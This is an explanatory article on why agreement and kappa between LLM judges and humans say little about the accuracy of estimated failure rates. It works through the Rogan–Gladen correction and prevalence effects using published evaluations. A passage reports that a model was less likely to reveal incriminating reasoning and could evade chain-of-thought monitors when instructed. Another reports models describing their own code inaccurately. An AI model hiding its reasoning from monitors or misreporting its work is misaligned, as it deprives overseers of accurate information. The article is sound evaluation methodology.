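# Why judge–human agreement and kappa do not show how accurate an estimated failure rate is

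## How a judge's failure rate is produced and checked

A language model's failure rate is the share of its outputs that are failures of a defined kind, such as fabricated facts or harassing replies. Developers want to know this rate before they release a model and while people use it. Counting failures by hand is slow because the ones that matter most are often rare, so someone has to read many outputs to find a few. Developers and researchers therefore often use a second language model, called a judge (or sometimes a grader or monitor). The judge receives each output with a description of the failure and labels the output as a failure or not. They then publish the share labeled as failures, the flagged rate, as the failure rate.

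Because judges make mistakes, researchers usually check them on a validation sample, a smaller set of outputs that both the judge and humans label. They then report how well the two sets of labels match, as percent agreement or as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for matches expected by chance. If the labels match well, they call the judge reliable and accept the failure rate it produced.

The last step is the weak one, because a judge can give the same label as a human on almost 97% of outputs and still produce a failure rate nearly four times too high.

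### The procedure in use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI runs the procedure at scale. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, then labelled that reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders labelled real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In live use of GPT-5.4, the graders flagged 63.4 replies per 100,000 for harassment and 322.3 for fabricated facts.

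Williams and colleagues describe the rates as outputs of fixed measurement procedures that "have been validated but may be imperfect". The validation was done earlier, for OpenAI's system cards (the safety documents that a developer publishes with a model). Their test compares the forecast before release with the rate after it, but both figures come from the same graders. A grader that wrongly flags 50 harmless replies in every 100,000 will do so both times, so the forecast can closely match the later rate even though both are wrong.

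OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two such validations. One tested a grader that searched the web and marked factual errors in replies. Humans independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements, concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did, and justified using it on that basis. According to the grader's labels, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 65% lower than that of its predecessor, o3.

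The other validation concerns a monitor that checked the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for deception. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI gave no agreement figure for this monitor, but reported a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on a separate internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. These figures are better evidence than agreement alone, but correcting the flagged rates also requires the monitor's specificity, which OpenAI did not report.

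Flag counts are also presented as evidence without a validation figure. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Four cells and what they define

An output with both a human label and a judge's label falls into one of four cells. For now, we treat the human label as correct, though humans also make mistakes, and those mistakes change the calculations.

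Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are failures. The judge flags 80% of the failures and passes 97% of the sound outputs. It therefore flags 80 failures and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 sound outputs and passes the other 9,603.

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
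| **Not a failure** | 297 false positives (FP) | 9,603 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

The judge has flagged 377 outputs, so the published figure would be 3.77%. The truth is 1%.

Every statistic that people use to describe a judge comes from these four cells.

| Term | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (π), also base rate or prevalence | (TP + FN) / all outputs | 1% |
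| Flagged rate (q) | (TP + FP) / all outputs | 3.77% |
| Sensitivity (Se), also recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
| Specificity (Sp) | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.97 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), also precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.21 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.998 |
| Agreement (A) | (TP + TN) / all outputs | 96.83% |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | πq + (1 − π)(1 − q) | 95.31% |
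| Kappa (κ) | (A − Pe) / (1 − Pe) | 0.32 |
| Youden's J | Se + Sp − 1 | 0.77 |

Sensitivity and specificity run along the rows of the first table. Each is the share of outputs with a given true status that the judge labels correctly. The predictive values run down the columns and give the chance that a given label from the judge is correct. This judge catches four failures in five, but about four in five of its flags are false alarms. Sound outputs outnumber failures 99 to 1, so the 3% of sound outputs that it wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of failures that it catches.

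Chance agreement is how often the human and the judge would match if they labelled outputs independently, each at their own failure rate. The human labels 1% of outputs as failures and the judge labels 3.77%, so they would both flag 0.04% of outputs and both pass 95.27%, and so match on 95.31%. Their actual agreement is 1.52 points above chance, out of a possible 4.69, so kappa is 1.52/4.69, or 0.32.

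Most of the 10,000 outputs have only the judge's label, which gives the table's column totals but not its four separate cells. Those cells are known only for the validation sample, and how closely they resemble the cells for the whole set depends on the sampling method.

### From the flagged rate back to the failure rate

The gap between 3.77% and 1% follows a simple rule. Flags come from two sources. Failures make up a share π of the outputs, and the judge flags a share Se of them. Sound outputs make up the remaining 1 − π, and the judge flags a share 1 − Sp of those, its false positive rate. Adding the two gives

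q = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

With the example's numbers that is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.008 + 0.0297 = 0.0377. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in π gives

q = π(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

which is a straight line. It starts at the false positive rate and climbs with slope J. Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by the slope recovers the failure rate:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

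This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, it gives (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0077 / 0.77 = 0.01, the 1% failure rate that the example began with. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula more readably as the flagged rate minus the false positive rate, divided by sensitivity minus the false positive rate. The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would raise on a model that never failed, and the denominator rescales the remainder.

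The straight line also shows whether the judge's failure rate is too high or too low. If the model in the example never failed, the judge would still flag 3% of its outputs. At a true failure rate of 5%, the judge flags 6.85%. Missed failures and false alarms cancel at a true failure rate of about 13%. Above that, the judge flags too few outputs, such as 26.1% when the true rate is 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this crossover for any judge. When failures are rare, the judge usually overestimates the rate because there are few failures to miss and many sound outputs to flag by mistake.

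A judge with a specificity of 0.97 would be useless for measuring rates as low as those in Williams and colleagues' study, and their graders must be far better than that. A grader that flags only 63.4 replies in 100,000 can have at most that many false positives, so its specificity on this traffic is at least about 99.94%. But even at a specificity of 99.95%, about 50 of the 63 flags would be false.

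The formula comes from diagnostic testing, where the "judge" is a blood test and the "failure" a disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the adjustment. Lee and colleagues applied it to AI judges in a paper that first appeared in 2025 and then at ICML 2026. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) repeats the derivation and identifies their estimator as Rogan and Gladen's. Sensitivity and specificity are easy to mix up between these papers because Lee and colleagues estimate accuracy, so their positive case is a correct answer. Their sensitivity is the specificity of a judge that looks for failures, and vice versa.

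*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections, a sensitivity of 0.941, and given a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people, a specificity of 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The specificity is based on only 32 people, and if the one who tested falsely positive had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been about 5.7%.

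Lee and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated AI judge and a real one. The simulated judge accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, and they repeated each setting 10,000 times. Confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel. Intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate. For the real judge, they used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models replied better. The raw scores gave biased win rates for all six models studied. A correction based on a random tenth of the human votes brought the bias closer to zero for all six. Because win rates are very different from rates of rare failures, this is evidence only that the algebra works with a real judge.

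The correction divides by J, so it becomes unreliable as J approaches zero. At J = 0, the judge flags failures and sound outputs equally often, so the flagged rate is the same whatever the failure rate, and the failure rate can't be recovered from it. According to Edwards and colleagues, Rogan and Gladen would not call such a process a test. When J is above zero, any error in the numerator is multiplied by 1/J, which is 1.3 for the judge in the example and 5 for a judge with J = 0.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) confirms that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as J falls.

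Comparing two models still requires these numbers. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the difference between their flagged rates is J times the true difference. The example's judge flags 3.77% of outputs from a model that fails 1% of the time and 4.54% from a model that fails 2% of the time, so a doubling of the true rate looks like a rise of about a fifth. Under the same condition, Astra's halved flag count would mean that its true rate had fallen by at least half. But this condition may not hold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that using one set of error rates for both models can introduce a systematic bias when the judge behaves differently on each. This is a particular concern for Astra because OpenAI also found that it is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags depended on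 reading that reasoning, some of the fall could be due to lower sensitivity. This possibility needs to be ruled out but is not an established finding, because OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

### What studies usually report

The correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but studies commonly report other measures. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) searched five databases and found 134 studies that used a language model to judge medical text, from discharge summaries to counselling replies. They described how well the judges matched human experts using three metrics they call widely reported: agreement, kappa and correlation (which suits graded scores better than yes-or-no labels). Thirteen studies reported agreement rates, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83,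 and ten reported Cohen's kappa, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. Li and colleagues interpret these results as moderate to strong alignment with experts.

The figures describe different tasks. The 0.66 came from a judge that sorted links between biomedical terms into four classes, and the 0.96 from a panel of four models that scored multiple-choice questions, with humans checking 500 samples. Agreement also depends on the choice of human reference. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority on only 51%. In a study that reported both statistics for the same data, agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to one rating category dominating the rest.

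Li and colleagues also list sensitivity and specificity among the metrics used in the 134 studies, but they do not count how many studies report either one. They warn that a judge's false negatives matter especially in safety-critical settings, because these let unsafe outputs pass without human review.

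## Reading a high agreement figure when failures are rare

A judge can exceed 96.8% agreement without detecting a single failure. Suppose the judge in the 10,000-output example passed every output without reading it. It would miss all 100 failures but be right about all 9,900 sound outputs, so it would agree with the truth 99% of the time, 2.2 percentage points more than the real judge. Yet it would report a failure rate of zero for every model.

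The first check on any agreement figure is to compare it with that of a judge that never flags a failure. Such a judge always scores 1 − π, where π is the share of the validation sample that the humans labelled as failures. If a report omits π, the reader can't tell whether 97% agreement is impressive or worse than never flagging anything.

The practice of comparing accuracy with the score from always predicting the common outcome predates language models. In March 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the country. He claimed that 95.6% to 98.6% of them were right, depending on the period and district. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the full table for 2,803 forecasts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed another 23 tornadoes and correctly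 forecast "no tornado" 2,680 times, so 96.6% of his forecasts were right. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

The real judge scores higher than the never-flagging judge only if more than half of its flags are correct. Both are right on the real judge's true negatives. The real judge is also right on its true positives, while the never-flagging judge is also right on the sound outputs that the real judge wrongly flags. The real judge's lead is therefore its true positives minus its false positives. In the example, the lead is 80 − 297, or −217 outputs in 10,000, which is the gap between 96.83% and 99%. For Finley, it is 28 − 72, or −44 forecasts.

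Judges in current use can also agree with the labels less often than a judge that never flags anything. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta on how to choose a judge, reports on two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 were violations. One judge agreed with the labels on 85% of responses and the other on 90%. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 91.7%. The two judges flagged 19.6% and 11.6% of responses, while the true violation rate was 8.3%.

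The agreement figure is higher for a judge that never flags than for the judge in the example, even though only the example judge is useful. It finds 80 of 100 failures, and the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the 1% failure rate from its flags. No correction can recover that rate from a judge that never flags.

### Agreement and precision at different failure rates

Agreement behaves this way because it is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the failure rate sets the weights. The judge is right on a share Se of the failures and a share Sp of the sound outputs, so

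A = π·Se + (1 − π)·Sp

At a failure rate of 1%, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity has an expected agreement of 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.9683, or 96.8%. Specificity accounts for 96.0 of those 96.8 points. If the judge caught no failures but kept its specificity, agreement would fall only to 96.0%. In a validation sample of 500 outputs, that 0.8-point drop is a difference of four labels, well within the sampling error of about 1.5 points either way. A developer who watched only the agreement figure could therefore fail to notice that the judge had stopped catching failures.

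The table below keeps the same judge, with sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.97, and changes only how often the model fails.

| True failure rate (π) | Agreement (A) | Agreement of a never-flagging judge | Flagged rate (q) | Share of flags that are correct (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.5% | 50% | 41.5% | 96% |
| 10% | 95.3% | 90% | 10.7% | 75% |
| 1% | 96.8% | 99% | 3.8% | 21% |
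| 0.1% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Agreement rises down the table while the flags become almost worthless. It rises because this judge is more accurate on sound outputs than on failures, and the share of sound outputs grows. Agreement levels off at 97%, the judge's specificity, and the flagged rate levels off at 3%, its false positive rate. The flagged rate is therefore nearly the same for a model that fails once in 100 outputs as for one that fails once in 1,000. When the failure rate is below about 3.6%, the never-flagging judge has higher agreement than this one.

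The last column takes a few steps to work out. Take 100,000 outputs at a failure rate of 0.1%:

1. The outputs contain 100 failures and 99,900 sound outputs.
2. The judge flags 80% of the failures, which gives 80 correct flags.
3. It also flags 3% of the sound outputs, which gives 2,997 false ones.
4. In all it raises 3,077 flags, and 80 / 3,077 is 2.6%.

As a formula,

PPV = π·Se / (π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp))

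The numerator of PPV is the share of all outputs that the judge flags correctly, and the denominator is q, the share that it flags, correctly or not. When failures are rare, nearly all flagged outputs are sound, so q barely changes as π falls, while the numerator falls in proportion to π. PPV therefore drops roughly tenfold between the last two rows, although the judge is the same in both.

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that an output is a failure, multiplied by Se / (1 − Sp), which is the judge's flagging rate on failures divided by its flagging rate on sound outputs. For this judge the multiplier is 0.80 / 0.03, or about 27. A flag is therefore a strong signal of failure, but if the odds start at 1 to 99, it raises them only to about 1 to 4.

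In a 100-item validation pilot in *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a study of how severe language models' factual errors are, the judges caught every severe error that the humans had identified, but they flagged about five times as many severe errors as a human would. Their specificity was 0.908 and their PPV was 0.182. These figures fit a sample with two severe errors, both caught, and nine false alarms among the other 98 items. If so, the perfect sensitivity rests on only two cases. The judges would have agreed with the humans on 91% of items, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 98%.

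### A judge that matched on 102 of 105 responses

A real never-flagging judge appeared in a study from November 2026. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. One task was to predict which children would be reported to a welfare hotline again. Historical data can mislead here because some children received help after the first report and would have been at more risk without it. Zhang and Coston examined whether the models dealt with this problem and whether they described their code honestly.

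One of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.8, also served as the judge and scored the responses on five measures. The "faithful description" measure is whether a response's explanation accurately describes its code. To check the judge on newer models, one of the two researchers hand-labelled 105 responses, covering all three settings and every version of the prompt. The judge and the researcher agreed on faithful description for 102 of the 105 responses, or 97.1%.

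The judge called every response faithful, including the three in which the researcher had found inaccurate explanations. If an inaccurate explanation counts as a failure, the judge's observed sensitivity was 0 out of 3 and its observed specificity was 102 out of 102. Its 2.9% disagreement with the researcher equals the sample's failure rate, as it would for any judge that flags nothing. Kappa for this measure was zero. Zhang and Coston published all of this themselves and said that they read agreement figures alongside the underlying disagreements.

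On the study's main measure, whether the code estimates the right quantity, the same judge matched the researcher on 104 of the same 105 responses. Based on the reported kappa, the rarer label came up about ten times, so the judge found nearly every case. It matched the researcher on only two more responses here than on the measure where it found none.

Missing three failures does not prove that the judge cannot detect this kind of error, since a judge that catches half of them would miss all three one time in eight. In a separate set of 45 responses, which Zhang and Coston picked for being unusual or hard to score, the judge and the researcher did flag some of the same explanations. The sample of 105 leaves the judge's sensitivity almost unknown, which is easy to overlook when agreement is 97%.

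The missing sensitivity matters for the paper's rate of misleading responses. Zhang and Coston count a response as misleading if it claims to estimate the intended quantity but its code estimates something else or its explanation misdescribes the code. By the judge's labels, 2 of the newer models' 1,350 responses (0.15%) were misleading when the prompt explained the setting, and 5 of 450 (1.1%) were when it gave no guidance. A judge that misses inaccurate explanations will also miss the misleading claims that depend on them. The researcher found inaccurate explanations in 2.9% of the hand-labelled sample. Only those in responses that also claim to estimate the intended quantity would count, and the paper doesn't report how many did, so the true rate of misleading responses could be close to the published one or several times higher.

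### The specificity that a rare rate demands

Developers also publish rates far below 1%, where false alarms are the greater worry. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These rates describe what users write, not how often the model fails, but the same arithmetic applies to failure rates.

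If the true rate is 0.01% and the detector has the example's sensitivity of 0.80, then 100 in a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 80 of them. For most of its flags to be correct, it must wrongly flag fewer than 80 of the other 999,900 messages, which requires a specificity above 99.992%. With the example's specificity of 97%, it would wrongly flag about 30,000. For suicidal thoughts, at a rate of 500 messages in a million, the specificity must exceed 99.96%.

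An agreement figure would not show whether a detector meets this standard. A detector exactly at the 99.992% threshold agrees with the truth on 99.99% of messages, and so does one that never flags anything.

In a footnote, OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods mature. But the post doesn't give the detection's precision, recall or specificity, so a reader can't work out what share of the 0.01% consists of real cases.

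*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic co-authors, reports an agreement figure with its rates. The study looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It started with about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out the irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. Opus rated 0.076% of the 1.5 million, or about 1,140 conversations, as severe.

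If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, there would be about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the total number it rated severe. For most of the severe ratings to be right, that error rate has to be below roughly 0.5%.

To validate Opus's ratings, a human labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 labels. Opus matched the human exactly on 74.29% of them and came within one level on 96.29%. Sharma and colleagues describe this as high agreement and cite the second figure in the main text. But a judge that rated every moderate conversation as severe would inflate the severe rate and still be within one level every time. Fifty conversations are also too few to detect an error that happens once in 200.

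When a behaviour is very rare, a classifier can have a very low false positive rate even if its flags are mostly or entirely false. In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues report signs that users had actually taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, but they had only a handful of positive examples with which to check that classifier. They argue that its false positive rate must be low, because a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections in a large dataset. The rate must be low, but that doesn't show that the flags are correct. The flagged 0.048% of 1.5 million is about 720 conversations, and if every one were a mistake, the false positive rate would still be only 0.048%. The published confidence interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, doesn't account for these possible mistakes, because it covers only chance variation in which conversations were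 sampled.

### What agreement does establish

Agreement does put a limit on how wrong the raw flagged rate can be. True positives count towards both the flagged rate and the failure rate, so subtracting one from the other cancels them and leaves

q − π = (false positives − false negatives) / all outputs

Quantification is the field that estimates how common a class is without needing every label to be right. Researchers in the field call the raw flagged rate "Classify and Count". *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) traces the bias in that rate to this same difference between false positives and false negatives.

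Disagreement, 1 − A, is the sum of the same two kinds of error. The difference between two counts can never be larger than their sum, and therefore

|q − π| ≤ 1 − A

If a judge labels 97% of outputs correctly, the share of outputs it flags is within three percentage points of the true failure rate, whatever its sensitivity and specificity. This bound is quite useful when failures are common. If the judge flags 50% of outputs, the true rate is between 47% and 53%, and few decisions would depend on the difference.

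When the true failure rate is 1%, the same guarantee is nearly useless. The judge in the example flags 3.77% of outputs and mislabels 3.17%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.60%, if every mistake is a false alarm, to 6.94%, if every mistake is a miss. The top of that range is more than 11 times the bottom. Here the estimated rate is off by 2.77 points, close to the maximum of 3.17, because 297 of the judge's 317 mistakes are false alarms and only 20 misses offset them.

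Agreement similarly limits how low sensitivity can be, because every miss is a disagreement. If half the outputs are failures and agreement is 97%, the misses are at most 3% of outputs, or 6% of failures, so sensitivity is at least 94%. If only 1% of outputs are failures, the same agreement means there are three times as many disagreements as failures, so the judge could have missed every failure. More generally, a judge that fails the never-flagging check, with agreement no higher than 1 − π, could have a sensitivity of zero.

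To guarantee that a 1% failure rate is estimated to within 0.1 percentage points, the bound requires agreement of at least 99.9%. If humans check n random outputs and never disagree with the judge, the true disagreement rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing 99.9% agreement would therefore take about 3,000 outputs without a single disagreement. A validation sample of a few hundred is too small, even if the humans and the judge agree on every output.

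The bound also applies only to the population that the validation sample represents. Researchers often add extra failures to the sample to have enough to examine, as Sharma and colleagues did with conversations that a first classifier had predicted to be severe. Agreement on such a sample limits the error on a similar mixture, but the error on real traffic can be much larger. For example, suppose a judge catches every failure and passes 77% of sound outputs. On a sample that is half failures, it agrees with the humans 88.5% of the time, the same as the judge in the table's first row, so the error there is at most 11.5 points. On traffic where 1% of outputs are failures, it flags 23.8% of outputs, an error of almost 23 points.

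### A correct rate from a judge with many errors

The error in the raw rate depends only on the difference between the number of false positives and false negatives, so a judge can make many mistakes and still get the rate right. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example of an imperfect classifier that counts exactly 1,000 positives, the correct number, because its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

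*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) audited three small open models that labelled tweets. One of them, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hate speech, which matched the true rate exactly. But it missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets (31.6%) and wrongly flagged 68 of the 285 benign ones (23.9%). Kotte calls this "accidental cancellation" and warns that a researcher who validated only the overall rate might conclude that Zephyr is a trustworthy annotator.

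Those 136 mistakes put Zephyr's agreement at 72.8%, which is poor by the usual standards, but its estimated rate was exactly right. The judge in the running example has 96.8% agreement, and its estimated rate is nearly four times too high. Mistral, another model Kotte tested, also had low agreement, but its errors didn't offset one another. It missed only 5.1% of hateful tweets but flagged 60.4% of benign ones, so its agreement was about 63% and its estimated rate was 75.2%, which is 32 points too high.

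Zephyr's success depended on the mix of tweets. With those error rates, the mistakes cancel only when about 43% of tweets are hateful, which was roughly the share in this dataset. With the same error rates on a feed where 1% of tweets were hateful, Zephyr would label about 24% as hateful.

The match was fragile even on the same 500 tweets. When Kotte let Zephyr reason briefly before answering, its miss rate fell from 31.6% to 20.2%. It flagged 47.0% of tweets, which implies that its false alarms also fell slightly, to about 22% of benign tweets. Agreement therefore rose from 73% to about 79%. Zephyr improved on every measure of individual labels, but its estimate of the rate went from exactly right to four percentage points too high.

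## Reading a kappa value

Percent agreement counts every match between judge and human, including those expected by chance. If two raters each flag a random fifth of outputs, they will both flag 4% and both pass 64%, so they will match on 68%. Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for these chance matches. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) traces the idea to a measure that Scott introduced in 1955 and Cohen extended.

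Kappa is the amount by which judge–human agreement exceeds chance, divided by the most it could exceed chance. In the running example, agreement is 1.52 percentage points above chance out of a possible 4.69, so kappa is 0.32.

A judge that never flags anything matches the human on 9,900 of the 10,000 outputs. The same number of matches would be expected by chance, so its kappa is zero. This makes kappa more informative than agreement, which was 99% for the same judge. In Zhang and Coston's study, the judge that called all 105 explanations faithful had a kappa of zero for the same reason.

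Kappa corrects for matches that occur by chance, which are more common when failures are rare. Kappa therefore depends on the failure rate as well as on the judge.

### Kappa in terms of the judge's error rates

To see how strong this dependence is, compare the judge with one that flags the same share of outputs, q, at random. On failures, the real judge flags a share Se and the random one a share q. Since q = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp), the difference Se − q comes to (1 − π)J, where J is Se + Sp − 1. On sound outputs, the real judge passes a share Sp and the random one a share 1 − q, and the difference comes to πJ. Weighting each difference by the share of outputs it applies to gives the agreement above chance:

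A − Pe = π(1 − π)J + (1 − π)πJ = 2π(1 − π)J

The room above chance, 1 − Pe, is the share of outputs on which the random judge and the human would differ. Either the output is a failure and the random judge passes it, or it is sound and the random judge flags it, so this share is π(1 − q) + q(1 − π). Dividing one by the other gives

κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

For the running example, that is 0.01525 / 0.04695 = 0.32, as before.

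Kraemer analysed kappa's dependence on prevalence in 1979, and in 1988 Thompson and Walter wrote kappa in terms of prevalence and both raters' sensitivity and specificity. The formula above is the special case of theirs in which the human rater is always right. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, cite both papers for the concern that kappa changes with prevalence.

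In the next table, the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.97, and only the model's failure rate changes. The last column gives the verbal label that researchers commonly attach to each kappa.

| True failure rate (π) | Agreement (A) | Chance agreement (Pe) | Kappa (κ) | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.5% | 50.0% | 0.77 | substantial |
| 10% | 95.3% | 81.4% | 0.75 | substantial |
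| 1% | 96.8% | 95.3% | 0.32 | fair |
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 0.05 | slight |

Although the judge is the same in every row, agreement rises down the table while kappa falls sharply. When half the outputs are failures, kappa equals J. It changes little between 50% and 10%, peaking at about 0.80 in between, which may be why people who work with fairly common categories seldom notice a problem. Below a few per cent, the numerator shrinks in proportion to π, but the denominator can't shrink below the judge's false positive rate, here about 3%, so any judge that raises some false alarms will have a kappa close to zero if failures are rare enough.

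A low kappa does not by itself show that a judge is bad. Suppose a developer improves a model so that it fails on 0.5% of outputs instead of 5%. The judge's kappa falls from 0.66 to 0.20, although the judge has not changed. A team that tracked kappa from release to release would mistake the model's improvement for a decline in the judge.

The other error is to assume that a high kappa from a balanced sample also holds on real traffic. A developer might validate the judge on 500 failures and 500 sound outputs and correctly report a kappa of 0.77 for that sample. On traffic where 1% of outputs are failures, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.32 and would report nearly four times the true failure rate. If 0.1% were failures, the reported rate would be about 31 times the true rate.

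A balanced sample can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. A second judge might catch 95% of failures but also flag 10% of sound outputs. On the balanced sample, its kappa is 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the judge in the example. At a failure rate of 1%, the second judge has the lower kappa, about 0.14, and flags almost 11% of outputs.

### Why the labels do not travel

The labels in the table come from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, a kappa of zero or less is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these cut-offs were arbitrary but still recommended the scale as a useful guideline.

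The larger problem with kappa's arbitrary cut-offs is that they don't rank judges consistently across different failure rates. A judge that misclassifies 20% of failures and 20% of sound outputs has a kappa of 0.60 on a balanced sample, which is rated "moderate". A judge that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags only 0.5% of sound outputs is far better on both kinds of output, but when the failure rate is 0.1%, its kappa is 0.27, which is rated only "fair". At that failure rate, the weaker judge's kappa is below 0.01.

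A reader can learn little from "substantial agreement" without knowing the failure rate in the validation sample. The same is true of the median kappa of 0.78 in Li and colleagues' review of medical judges, because the studies behind it covered tasks with different mixes of labels.

### Two paradoxes from medicine

Doctors ran into these problems long before anyone used a language model as a judge. In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways in which kappa seems to defy common sense, and Shankar and Bangdiwala reproduce both with cell counts.

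The better-known paradox is that high agreement can come with a low kappa. In each column below, two raters answer yes or no for 100 cases and agree on 85 of them.

| | Balanced answers | Mostly "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 9 | 10 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 6 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 5 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 78% |
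| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

In the right-hand column, both raters say yes to nearly everything, so chance alone would produce 78 matches. They achieve 7 of the 22 additional matches possible.

This kind of table doesn't fully support the common claim that kappa is unfair to good raters when one answer is rare, because the raters in the two columns aren't equally good. If we treat the first rater as correct, the second recognises 45 of the 51 "no" cases in the balanced column but only 5 of 10 in the other. Some of the fall in kappa reflects this real weakness. The agreement figure doesn't show it, and stays at 85%, because the other column has so few "no" cases to get wrong.

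A recent veterinary example has the same feature. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) used data from two examiners who had checked dogs' eyes for an inherited abnormality and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. For the left eyes, the examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs (88%), passing 52 and rejecting one, and kappa was 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the examiners agreed on passing 27 dogs and rejecting 26, with the seven disagreements unchanged. Agreement was still 88%, but kappa was now 0.77.

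The jump is a good warning against comparing kappas between studies, which is how Kowalska and colleagues use it. It overstates the effect of prevalence, though, because the simulation holds agreement constant and not the examiners' accuracy. In the real data, the first examiner rejected two left eyes and the second examiner rejected one of those two. In the altered data, the second examiner rejected 26 of 27. If the second examiner had kept the accuracy shown in the real data, balancing the sample would have raised kappa only to about 0.40. The rest of the rise to 0.77 comes from giving the dogs a better examiner. (With only two rejected eyes to go on, even the 0.40 is a rough figure.)

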